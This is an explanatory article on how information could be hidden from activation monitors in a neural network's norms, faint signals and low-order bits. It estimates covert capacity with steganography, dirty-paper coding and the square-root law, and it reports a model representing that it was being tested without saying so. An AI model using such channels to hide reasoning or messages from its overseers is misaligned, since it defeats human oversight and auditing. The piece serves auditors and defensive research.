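# Hidden information in the scale and precision of a neural network's internal states

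## What scale and precision are, and what counts as hiding

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the list it receives and outputs a new one. The list produced at one layer for one piece of input is an *activation*, and in a large language model it usually holds thousands of numbers. People build tools that read activations to learn what a model is computing beyond the text it writes. Most of these tools rely on which numbers are large compared with the others and which are positive or negative. They make little use of the overall size of the list's values, components much smaller than the rest, or the last digits of each number. A model could in principle carry information in any of those places, and an auditor, meaning anyone who has to vouch for what a model is doing, needs to know whether it does.

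In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, one activation runs through the whole network. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. This running total is called the *residual stream*, and this way of describing it comes largely from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, whatever an early layer writes stays there for later layers to use until one of them cancels it. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that early layers wrote features into a small part of the stream and later layers read them. In the older model GPT-2, one such part had only three dimensions.

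### Norm and direction

An activation of two numbers, such as (3, 4), can be drawn as an arrow from the origin. By the Pythagorean theorem, its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, which is called the *norm*. Dividing both numbers by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length one that points the same way, which is called the *direction*. The activation (6, 8) has a norm of 10 but the same direction, so a tool that uses only the direction returns the same answer for both activations.

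Discarding the norm is often sensible because transformers do something similar internally. A *normalisation layer* (LayerNorm or RMSNorm) rescales the activation to a standard size before the next layer uses it. In most current designs, only a copy is rescaled, and the residual stream keeps its own size. Norms also differ for mundane reasons. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they vary considerably between models, between positions in a text and between retrained versions of one model, and therefore scores its reconstructions by angle only.

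The faint arrow (−0.04, 0.03) is 0.05 long and at a right angle to (3, 4). Adding the two gives (2.96, 4.03), which has a norm of 5.00025 and points about half a degree away from the original direction. A tool that reads directions receives this change, but it is very small next to everything else.

A more realistic activation has 4,096 numbers. Suppose each is about 1 in size, some positive and some negative, so the norm is about √4096 = 64. If a faint signal moves every number up or down by 0.01, the signal's norm is 0.64, about one per cent of the activation's, as in the two-number case. Its squared norm, the measure engineers use for power, is about one ten-thousandth of the activation's.

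### How a computer stores a number

Computers store such numbers in *floating point*, which is scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign. A group of bits called the exponent selects a power of two, and so sets the rough size. The remaining bits, the fraction (or mantissa), say how far the number lies between that power of two and the next one up. The industry standard for 8-bit formats, by Micikevicius, Oberman and colleagues (2023), in *OCP 8-bit Floating Point Specification (OFP8)*, gives the rule for ordinary values as

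value = (−1)^S × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M / 2^m)

where S is the sign bit, E the stored exponent, M the fraction read as a whole number and m the count of fraction bits. The bias is a fixed constant that lets the exponent go negative.

One third is a good test because its binary digits never end. It equals 1.3333… × 2⁻², so the exponent is −2 and the fraction has to hold 0.3333…, whose binary digits are 010101…. Every format therefore has to round one third to the nearest value it can hold.

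| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Fraction stored for 1/3 | Value stored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 8 | 23 | 01010101010101010101011 | 0.33333334 | 0.000003% |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 0101011 | 0.333984375 | 0.2% |
| FP8, E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 011 | 0.34375 | 3.1% |
| FP8, E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 01 | 0.3125 | 6.3% |

The 16-bit format bf16 has as many exponent bits as the 32-bit format but sixteen fewer fraction bits, so it covers nearly the same range of sizes with only two or three reliable decimal digits. FP8 comes in two versions, named for their numbers of exponent (E) and fraction (M) bits, and neither is reliable much beyond the first decimal digit. *Low-order bits* are those at the right-hand end of the fraction. They change the value least, and they are the first to be lost in *quantisation*, the conversion of a model to a coarser format.

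The gap between neighbouring values grows with their size. In bf16, it is about 0.008 for values between 1 and 2, and 2 for values between 256 and 512. Doubling an activation raises every exponent by one and leaves every fraction unchanged, as long as all the values stay within range. The norm and the low-order bits are therefore separate places to put information. The faint signal of 0.01 is a little over one bf16 step for numbers between 1 and 2, and less than a tenth of an E4M3 step. FP8 wouldn't necessarily erase it, because the signal is spread over 4,096 numbers that don't all round the same way.

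The number format determines which digits exist. *BAPS* (2026), a paper on low-precision arithmetic, describes bf16 as the preferred 16-bit format for training. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) proposed the two FP8 encodings and recommended E4M3 for weights and activations, and E5M2 for gradients, the correction signals that training uses. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026), from Huawei, trains language models with their main matrix multiplications in 4-bit formats. In most of the 2022 paper's training experiments, only the inputs to the heavy matrix arithmetic were reduced to FP8, and the outputs stayed in a wider format. A model that its makers describe as running in FP8 may still have a 16-bit residual stream, so an auditor has to ask which format the particular activation uses.

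### The monitors and the places they may miss

A *monitor* is any tool that reads activations to show what the model is computing. The simplest is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect one property, such as whether the input is in French. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, and people or other models then label each direction.

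A *natural language autoencoder* uses English in place of the dictionary (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). It pairs two language models. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt version is close to the original. A related tool, the *activation oracle*, is a single model that answers questions about activations placed in its prompt. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls both tools "readers" because they produce text that another monitor can check.

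Three places deserve an auditor's attention: the norm, small-amplitude signals, and low-order bits. The norm is one number per activation. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never receive it, because the method first rescales every activation to length one. Small-amplitude signals are components much weaker than the rest of the activation, like the 0.01 shifts above. They form a pattern across many numbers, and a tool can receive the whole pattern and still fail to reproduce it. Low-order bits belong to each number separately. The last two overlap when a signal is so faint that it moves each number by about one rounding step, but a signal can be small relative to the activation and still be much larger than a rounding step. Small-amplitude signals and low-order bits can also hold far more information than the norm, because an activation contains thousands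 of numbers.

### Three conditions for hiding

Information counts as hidden here if it meets three conditions. Some part of the system has to write it, so that the place storing it varies with what it represents. Some later part of the system, or an outside party, has to read it, so that behaviour or knowledge somewhere depends on it. And the monitor in use has to fail to detect it. Every activation has low-order bits that could store information, but their existence alone doesn't count as hiding, because in most cases they may well be rounding error that nothing uses.

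An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues illustrates evidence for the first two in a harmless case. They gave the language model Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had begun the second line, the autoencoder's text already mentioned a rabbit, so information about the rhyme was in the activation. To test whether the model used it, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the residual stream at that one position. When the change was large enough, the model stopped rhyming on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and the researchers suggested possible causes such as an imperfect reconstruction or a plan spread over several positions.

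Whether the rhyme was hidden depends on the monitor. Someone who read only the model's output would have seen no sign of it at the line break, but the autoencoder detected it. A claim that a model "hides" something is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which monitor missed the information.

The three conditions don't require a motive. Information about a rhyme, for example, can meet them without the model trying to conceal it. Information that meets them may have escaped a monitor simply because nobody thought to look where it was stored, or it may have been put there so that the monitor would miss it. In the second case, the monitor's blind spot is part of the reason the information is there, either because a person put it there or because training penalised only what the monitor detected.

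If information went unnoticed only because nobody looked for it, a better monitor may solve the problem. But a better monitor used in the same way could cause the information to move somewhere else if it was originally there because the old monitor couldn't detect it. Most of the available evidence concerns the first case. This includes the more striking finding from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where the autoencoders revealed signs that the model was representing its situation as a test without mentioning this in its text. The finding is good evidence that the text was an incomplete record, but not that anything had arranged for it to be incomplete.

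### Older versions of the problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described this problem in computer security. A customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to its owner. Even if the customer blocks files and messages, the program can encode a few bits in the amount of a bill sent to the owner. It can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, which another program can detect as changes in speed. Lampson used the term *covert channel* only for paths like the second, which nobody intended to carry information at all, but later writers use it more broadly. The load channel is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding can send a message through it reliably, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the program has any effect on the system. The same reasoning applies to a faint signal in an activation.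 Lampson also doubted that there was any rigorous way to list every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and suggested that a customer who can tolerate some leakage could instead limit how much the channels can carry.

Lampson's program leaks information through a channel that the customer isn't watching, but information can also be hidden from someone who reads everything. In the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983, two prisoners want to plan an escape, and the warden will carry their letters only if he can read them. Hiding a message from such a warden is called *steganography*, which conceals that the message exists, whereas encryption conceals only what it says. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives a one-bit version, in which two different coded texts decode to the same innocent message. The warden decodes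 whichever text arrives and correctly concludes that the words conceal nothing, but the receiver notes which text was sent, and that choice is the bit. Similarly, a monitor that reads only direction can't distinguish the activations (3, 4) and (6, 8), so the choice between them can carry a bit.

How well hidden is such a message? Christian Cachin proposed a measure in 1998, and the fuller version is Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*. Let P_C be the probability distribution of innocent messages and P_S that of messages with something inside. The warden sees one message and has to decide which distribution it came from. Cachin measures security by the relative entropy between them,

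D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In that case the scheme is perfectly secure, and the warden can do no better than guess. Otherwise the value limits how well any warden can do. One who never raises a false alarm will miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−D), so at D = 0.1 at least 93 per cent of them get through. Repetition helps the warden a great deal. Over 100 independent messages the exponent grows from 0.1 to 10, and the best possible test could bring the miss rate down to somewhere around one in a thousand.

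Cachin's paper also includes a standard result that processing a message can never increase the relative entropy. Dividing activations by their norm is a form of processing, so if innocent and message-carrying activations differ only in norm, the relative entropy between them may be large before the division but is exactly zero after it. The third condition for hiding can therefore be stated mathematically as a small relative entropy between the two distributions as the monitor receives them, however large it was in the network.

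The measure assumes that everyone knows both distributions, but an auditor rarely has activations known to be innocent. Cachin also notes that a message encrypted with a one-time pad, a perfect form of encryption, looks exactly like random bits, so it counts as perfectly secure under the model if innocent messages are random bits too. But no warden would let prisoners send each other random bits. This safeguard is weaker for low-order bits, because an auditor would expect those digits to look close to random anyway.

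## Estimating how much information would fit

The simplest estimate is the amount of memory an activation occupies. For 4,096 numbers in bf16, that is 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, so the activation can't hold more than that. But the model already uses many of those bits, and a message that overwrote the signs and exponents would probably stop it from working. Hidden information has to fit into changes that the model tolerates, and rounding obscures the smallest of those changes.

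### Signal and noise

In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how much information a signal can carry through noise. For noise that follows the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, the formula is

C = ½ log₂(1 + S/N)

where C is the largest number of bits that each number can carry reliably, S is the power of the signal (the average of its square) and N is the power of the noise. The ratio S/N is the *signal-to-noise ratio*.

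In the running example, suppose that all 4,096 numbers are a little above 1 in size, so that neighbouring bf16 values are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. Rounding moves a number by at most half a step in either direction. Errors spread evenly over that range have a standard deviation, or typical size, of one step divided by √12, which is about 0.0023. If the faint signal has a standard deviation of 0.01, then

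S/N = (0.01 / 0.00226)² ≈ 19.7

C = ½ log₂(20.7) ≈ 2.18 bits per number

4,096 × 2.18 ≈ 8,900 bits

The estimate of about 8,900 bits is about 14 per cent of the raw storage, or a little over a kilobyte. The noise leaves about 4.5 distinguishable levels in each number. A signal that moves each number up or down by exactly 0.01 has the same power but just two levels, so it can't carry more than 4,096 bits. To get near 8,900, the signal has to change the numbers by a range of amounts.

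By the same formula, even a faint signal can carry substantial information. A signal ten times weaker, with a standard deviation of 0.001, is only about an eighth of a rounding step, but it could still carry about 530 bits because each of the 4,096 numbers contributes a small fraction of a bit.

The 8,900 figure relies on several approximations. It treats rounding error as Gaussian, which it isn't, and Gaussian noise leaves room for less information than any other noise of the same power. Counting the bf16 values that the signal can reach gives about 2.4 bits per number, so this approximation makes the estimate about a tenth too low. Real activations also vary widely in size, and larger numbers have coarser steps, so the room for a signal of fixed strength varies from one number to the next.

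Other approximations make the estimate too high. The estimate treats rounding at this one point as the only noise, although later layers add their own outputs and rounding errors. Deliberately added noise or a coarser number format would reduce the capacity further. The formula also assumes ideal encoding and decoding, which a neural network's layers may not achieve. An auditor can therefore treat 8,900 bits as a rough upper limit on what a signal of this strength could carry under these conditions.

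### Writing over an existing activation

The calculation so far has ignored the largest obstacle, which is that the signal is added to an activation a hundred times its size and the reader receives only the sum. If the reader had to treat the activation as noise, S/N would be about 0.0001, and all 4,096 numbers together could carry only 0.3 bits.

Costa's *Writing on Dirty Paper* (1983) showed that this loss is avoidable if the writer knows the activation in advance. The title refers to writing on a sheet that already has dirt on it, which the writer can see but the reader can't tell from ink. In the notation of Özyılkan, Ülger and Erkip's *Learning to Write on Dirty Paper* (2025), the reader receives Y = X + S + N, where X is the writer's signal, S is now the existing interference, known only to the writer, and N is random noise. Costa proved that the capacity is still ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²),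 where P is the power of the signal and σ² that of the noise, so it doesn't depend on the interference. Costa's proof assumed that the interference was Gaussian, but *Asymptotic Estimates in Information Theory with Non-Vanishing Error Probabilities* (2015) notes that the result doesn't require this.

In a simple scheme for doing this, the writer and reader agree that even multiples of 0.02 mean 0 and odd multiples mean 1. If the activation contains 1.237, the writer moves it to 1.24 (62 × 0.02) to write a 0, or to 1.22 (61 × 0.02) to write a 1. The reader finds the nearest multiple and checks whether it is even or odd, which doesn't require knowing the original value. The typical change is about 0.012, close to the strength of the signal in the running example. Rounding to bf16 is too small to cause a mistake.

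This scheme carries one bit per number. Costa proved that coding long runs of numbers together can reach the full capacity. Engineers have used the idea in digital watermarking, as *A Practical Dirty Paper Coding Applicable for Broadcast Channel* (2010) mentions. In the one-bit scheme, the altered numbers cluster around multiples of 0.02, which an auditor could look for.

Neural networks can learn such codes when training rewards them directly. Özyılkan and colleagues trained a small writer network and a small reader network together, with interference thirty times as powerful as the noise. The writer learned a repeating pattern much like the even-and-odd scheme, and at low signal-to-noise ratios the pair made fewer errors than the standard hand-designed methods they were compared with. The researchers built the networks from sine functions, which helped because sine functions repeat. With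 a more common building block, the leaky ReLU, the learned code was less regular and needed about 50% more power for a similar error rate.

Costa's assumption partly fits a transformer. A layer reads the residual stream before adding to it, so it has access to the activation it is writing over. But it can't predict exactly what the layers between it and the reader will add, and the unpredictable part counts as noise and lowers the capacity.

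### The norm

Suppose the norm can vary between 64 and 128 and a reader can distinguish norms that differ by 1 per cent. This range contains about 70 steps of 1 per cent, and log₂ 70 is about 6, so the norm carries about 6 bits. Making the resolution a hundred times finer would raise this only to about 13 bits.

A model computes a new activation for every token (a word or piece of a word), so over a text of 1,000 tokens, the norms at one layer could carry about 6,000 bits. That would be enough for a short message, but a pattern across the 4,096 numbers in a single activation could carry more.

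### How much could go unnoticed

Shannon's formula gives the amount of information a reader could recover, whether or not anyone else would notice the signal. That amount changes a great deal if a well-informed monitor must not notice the signal.

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proved the central result for Gaussian noise. In its setting, a warden watches n noisy values and must decide whether they contain a message. The warden knows how the sender constructs the code, but not the secret codebook that the sender and receiver share. The warden raises a false alarm with probability α and misses a real message with probability β. Blind guessing gives α + β = 1, so the sender wants to keep the sum close to 1.

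Under these conditions the sender can transmit at most a number of bits proportional to √n, so four times as many values allow a message only twice as long. This limit is called the *square-root law*. If the sender tries to exceed it, then as n grows, either the warden almost certainly detects the message or the receiver can't decode it reliably.

In *Hiding Information in Noise*, Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015) informally derive that the amount of information that can be hidden in n noisy values is proportional to √n. The total power of the noise is proportional to n on average, but it varies by chance by an amount proportional to √n. To escape notice, a message must add no more power than this chance variation, which limits it to an amount proportional to 1/√n per value. According to *Finite Blocklength Analysis of Gaussian Random coding in AWGN Channels* (2019), n values carry at most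 ½ n log(1 + S/N), where S is the message's power per value and N is the noise's. For weak signals, this is nearly proportional to n × S/N. Since S is proportional to 1/√n, the total is proportional to n × 1/√n = √n.

Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, found the constant for a case that resembles an auditor's. Their warden first subtracts the best available prediction of the innocent part and then tests what is left over. For large n, the longest message that stays within the limit is about

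(σ₀² / (σ_B² ln 2)) × √δ × √n bits

where σ₀² is the power of the warden's leftovers when there is no message and σ_B² is the power of the receiver's noise. The limit δ applies to the relative entropy between leftovers with and without a message, here in natural logarithms. Setting δ to 0.02 keeps α + β at 0.9 or above, so the warden does little better than guessing.

Suppose that a monitor could predict the activation in the running example so well that only rounding error was left over. The two noise powers would then be equal, and the 4,096 numbers could carry about 13 bits unnoticed, compared with 8,900 when nobody was testing. The signal would need a standard deviation of about 0.00015. The monitor would easily detect the original signal of 0.01, because it would make the leftover power about twenty times larger, while chance changes it by only about 2 per cent.

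Predicting an activation that precisely is difficult. The table combines the power limit of Ahmadi and colleagues with Shannon's formula to show how much information would fit when the monitor predicts less precisely. It assumes that the numbers in each activation have a standard deviation of 1 and that rounding is the reader's only source of noise.

| Share of the variation the monitor predicts | Strongest signal within the limit (standard deviation) | Room in 4,096 numbers |
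|---|---|---|
| None | 0.066 | 20,000 bits |
| 99% | 0.0067 | 6,700 bits |
| 99.99% | 0.0007 | 260 bits |
| Everything except rounding error | 0.00015 | 13 bits |

These figures are rough because the theory assumes that the leftovers are Gaussian and have known power, which may not be true of real activations. The trend still matters to an auditor, because even if a tool reproduces 99 per cent of the variation in an activation, the remaining 1 per cent could hide thousands of bits from a test based on the leftovers.

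More data helps the monitor. If the best-informed monitor tests 1,000 activations together, the limit on hidden information rises from 13 bits for one activation to about 410 bits in total, not 13,000. Even 13 bits is enough for some purposes. A single bit could record whether the model has concluded that it is being tested, so a low estimate of capacity doesn't rule out a short but important message.

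The law has exceptions that may apply to neural networks. Bash and colleagues (2015) note that a sender with a complete statistical model of the innocent material and a long enough secret key can hide a fixed number of bits per symbol, so the total grows in proportion to n. *Covert Communication with Channel-State Information at the Transmitter* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2017) finds a similar exception for Gaussian channels with random interference that the sender knows and the warden doesn't. The sender can cancel part of the interference and replace it with a message of matching size, so the combined signal looks the same as before. At suitable noise levels, this knowledge raises the covert capacity per value from zero to a positive amount. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) describes the advantage as a larger set of output distributions for the sender to choose from.

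A transformer layer that reads the residual stream before writing to it may be in a similar position, so an auditor shouldn't treat the square-root law as a guaranteed limit on what a model could hide. However, the results of Lee and colleagues assume a sufficiently long secret key. In a neural network, the learned weights would have to serve as that key. An auditor who has the weights therefore has the key in principle, although finding it among billions of numbers could be very difficult.

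### Spare bits in stored weights

Theory does not establish how much precision real networks need. Researchers can get some evidence by editing a network's weights, the numbers it learns during training and keeps fixed afterward, and measuring the effect.

Ivan (2022), in *Bit-wise Training of Neural Network Weights*, trained the individual bits of each weight in an image classifier called ResNet. The network performed as well as one trained in the usual way when training could change only three of each weight's 32 bits, the sign and the two most significant bits of the magnitude. The other 29 could hold random values, passages from *Hamlet* or 29 other small networks without a significant loss of accuracy. But Ivan had trained this network to work without relying on those 29 bits. In two networks trained in the usual way and then converted to the same format, only about the six lowest bits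 were dispensable.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models*, trained three networks to sort malicious software into ten families, then overwrote the low-order bits of the weights with text from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Of the 32 bits in each weight, they could overwrite 21 in a simple network, 22 in a convolutional network and 24 in a transformer with little loss of accuracy. Beyond those points accuracy fell sharply.

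The transformer still worked after each 32-bit floating-point weight lost all 23 of its fraction bits and the last bit of its exponent. That makes 24 spare bits in each of its 175.7 million weights, or about half a gigabyte in total. The paper gives the total as 3.92 gigabytes, an error that comes from confusing bits with bytes.

These results are striking partly because the experiments used 32-bit numbers. Converting those numbers to bf16 would remove the lowest 16 bits of each, and with them most of the spare room. The classification task was also narrow, and the transformer had a perfect score before it was altered, so a large language model may need more of its precision. In both experiments a person supplied the text, so the results show that the weights have room for it but don't show that a network would use that room.

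Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information training itself stores. They trained small language models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits, and because it is random, a model can't predict it from general knowledge. They calculated how many bits it would take to describe the data with the trained model's help, and subtracted this from the original total to get the amount the model had memorised. As they enlarged the dataset, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

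They then repeated the experiment with 32-bit numbers instead of bf16. The 16 extra bits raised the average amount memorised only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, because training may not find the weights that store the most, but they suggest that ordinary training leaves most low-order bits unused as storage. *Bits and Memories* (2026) similarly found that models could still reproduce almost all of their memorised text after their weights were cut to 8 bits.

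### How much text one vector can hold

Experiments on single vectors come closer to the running example. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) used the language model Llama-3.1-8B, whose input vectors contain 4,096 numbers in bf16. They kept the model fixed, placed one adjustable vector before a text, and tuned the vector for up to 5,000 steps until the model could predict the text from it. The longest texts that met their standard of 99 per cent accuracy had 1,568 tokens. The vector's raw storage capacity would limit it to about 3,860 tokens.

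The token count overstates what the vector contributes, because a language model can guess much of a text without it. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured how many bits of uncertainty the vector removed. For passages from books, the average was 4,866 bits, or 1.2 bits per number in the vector. For strings of random words, the model could recover only 792 tokens, but the vector still removed 4,541 bits of uncertainty. This makes bits a much steadier measure of capacity than text length.

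The 99 per cent standard is more lenient than it sounds, because the model received the correct preceding tokens at every step during scoring. When the model has to continue from its own output, one early mistake can make everything after it wrong. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found that vectors made by the earlier method with 1,568 tokens scored 99.96 per cent when the model was given the correct preceding tokens, but only 40 per cent when it continued from its own output. Their own method lengthens the text one token at a time and stops when it can no longer reconstruct the text perfectly. For Llama-3.1-8B it reached 1,438 tokens on average and 4,391 bits, about 1.1 bits per number. Restricting the search to fewer dimensions raised this to 1,697 tokens and 4,814 bits.

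The best measured results for an entire vector are about half of the 8,900 bits calculated for a faint signal inside one. The comparison is loose because these were input vectors, not activations from the middle of a network, and the model wasn't trained to read them. A reader trained together with the writer might recover more. But the gap suggests that the reader can limit capacity more than the number format does.

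Tarasov and colleagues tested this by cutting models down to their first few layers and briefly retraining them to repair the damage. Llama-3.1-8B could recover 97 tokens from a vector with one layer and 400 with four. An auditor estimating how much information a particular part of a network could recover should therefore consider how many layers lie between the suspected signal and the place where the model would use it.

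Filling a vector this way also disrupted the model. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, placing a crammed vector before the question reduced Llama's accuracy from 62 to 41 per cent, even though the original text was still present. On a test that required written answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector in the same position did little harm. The search had rewarded only reconstruction of the text. A hidden signal in a working model would also have to leave the model's other abilities intact, which probably means using much less of the vector.

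## Judging whether training would produce a hidden code

A network can have room for thousands of hidden bits without using it. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures its errors, so an auditor can start judging whether a hidden code is likely by looking at what raises or lowers the loss.

Training is more likely to produce a hidden code when three conditions hold. First, some part of the loss rewards keeping the information. Otherwise, nothing in training favours preserving it. Second, another part of the loss penalises showing the information openly. Without that penalty, the information will probably end up wherever it is easiest to write and read, and a monitor may well be able to read it there too. Third, training adjusts the writer and the reader together. A code works only if both use it, and a reader trained separately would learn it only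 by luck.

In the best-documented case, the penalty came from a loss meant only to make images look realistic, so it doesn't have to come from a monitor.

### Photographs stored in maps

CycleGAN is a method for training networks to translate between two kinds of image without matched pairs of examples. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) applied it to about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. Network F turned photographs into maps, and network G turned maps into photographs.

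Two kinds of loss guided the training. One came from additional networks called discriminators, which learn to distinguish generated images from real ones. It penalised F for maps that didn't look like real maps, and G for photographs that didn't look like real photographs. The other, the *cycle-consistency loss*, penalised any difference between an image and the version that came back after a round trip:

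‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

where x is a photograph and y is a map. The hope was that F would have to draw roads and buildings in the right places, because G would need them to rebuild the photograph.

The round trip recovered more detail than the generated maps appeared to contain. One photograph had a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The generated map showed that area as solid grey, yet G restored the dots precisely. Chu and colleagues saw this with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other sets of images. When they boosted the local contrast of a generated map, areas that had looked blank showed a fine-grained pattern that a real map lacked.

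They then added random noise to the maps before G received them. The reconstructed photographs changed by almost the maximum amount as soon as the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.01, which is three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file and too little for a person to notice. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. But noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel changed the reconstruction little. G therefore got most of its information from a faint, fine-grained signal, and little from the shapes a person would recognise as the map.

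The signal had some structure. The researchers pasted a tree into a field in two different places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees. But when they added one of the changes to an entirely different map, G didn't reliably draw a tree. So an auditor who worked out what a pattern meant in one map couldn't assume it meant the same in another.

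Chu and colleagues explain this by a difference in entropy, meaning the amount of variation in each kind of image. A single map corresponds to a vast number of photographs, which differ in details such as roof colour and tree position, so a map with no hidden signal doesn't contain enough information to rebuild the original photograph. The cycle-consistency loss still required those details to be recovered, while the discriminators penalised anything that made the map look unusual. Encoding the details in the map as a faint signal met both requirements.

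They also compare the training to an *adversarial attack*, in which someone searches for a tiny change to a network's input that produces a chosen output. They attacked G this way by looking for a map y that minimised ‖G(y) − x*‖, where x* was the photograph they wanted. Starting from virtually any map, they could find a faint change that made G produce that photograph. The cycle-consistency loss has almost the same form, so training F amounts to a continual attack on G. Unlike an ordinary attack, training also adjusts G to make the attack succeed. As training went on, smaller changes were enough to give a convincing result, which means that G had become more sensitive to faint signals.

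As one remedy, they suggest adding a fourth channel to the map's three colours, which could carry the extra information openly. Training would still reward keeping the information, but there would be no reason to disguise it. *StegoGAN* (2024) later took a related approach for images with content that has no counterpart in the other set. It moved the hidden signal out of the pixels and into an explicit part of the network's internal features.

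### Measuring and reducing the effect

In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) measured how much the translation relied on hidden signals. Besides maps, they used video game frames, which the network had to turn into label images with a different colour for each type of object. In one example, CycleGAN coloured a car as part building and part tree, then rebuilt the car perfectly from that wrong label image.

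To compute their "honesty" score, they replaced every pixel in the translated image with the nearest colour from the official palette, which removes faint variation, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Despite the name, a lower score is better. They also measured sensitivity to noise by adding up the change in the reconstruction as the noise rose from zero to 0.2.

The simpler of two changes to the training added noise to the translated image before the other network received it, which made a faint code unreliable. The second added a "guess" discriminator, which received an original image and its reconstruction in random order and had to identify the reconstruction. The usual discriminator never compares a real and a generated image of the same scene, so it is poorly suited to detecting a hidden signal.

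| Images | Training | Honesty score (lower is better) | Noise sensitivity | Accuracy of the translated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | Original CycleGAN | 27.4 | 447 | 22.6% |
| Video game | With noise | 9.2 | 94 | 24.0% |
| Video game | With guess discriminator | 11.4 | 213 | 23.7% |
| Aerial photographs | Original CycleGAN | 21.8 | 251 | 23.3% |
| Aerial photographs | With noise | 12.3 | 222 | 24.2% |
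| Aerial photographs | With guess discriminator | 7.5 | 235 | 24.1% |

The honesty scores are better evidence than the tolerance to noise, because a network trained on noisy images should tolerate noise whatever else it has learned, while neither change trained the networks on the palette colours used for the honesty scores. The scores vary a good deal between images, and neither change brought them to zero. With the guess discriminator, the network still hid details such as road markings. The small gains in accuracy fit a prediction by Chu and colleagues that networks unable to hide information might have to learn more meaningful translations.

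A third set of images complicates the explanation based on entropy. It showed two computer-generated people performing the same actions, so each image of one person matched exactly one image of the other, and translating between them didn't require losing any details. CycleGAN still became sensitive to noise, with a score of 6.5, but training with noise reduced the score to 1.1. An auditor therefore can't rule out a hidden code just because the visible output has enough room for the information.

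### Faint patterns in ordinary data

In CycleGAN, training made the reader sensitive to a faint signal while a partner learned to write it. Image classifiers become sensitive to faint patterns even without a partner, because ordinary photographs already contain some that help to predict the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this idea precise for a classifier with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. A feature is useful if

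E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over the data. In other words, the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is *robustly* useful if this remains true when an adversary makes the worst possible small change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A *non-robust* feature is useful on ordinary images, but an adversary can reverse its relation to the label with changes that people barely notice.

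To test whether such features are enough to learn from, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image very slightly so that an existing classifier put it in another class, then relabelled it with that class. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", which would look wrong to a person. They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It scored 63.3 per cent, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing.

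That version assigned the wrong labels at random, so the visible shapes were nearly useless for prediction. A harder version gave every class its own fixed wrong label. If all the dogs are labelled "cat", a classifier that learns the visible shapes will call ordinary dogs cats and fail the test. The new classifier still scored 43.7 per cent, so it must have learned a good deal from the faint changes alone. Ordinary training favours more predictive patterns, whether they are faint or obvious.

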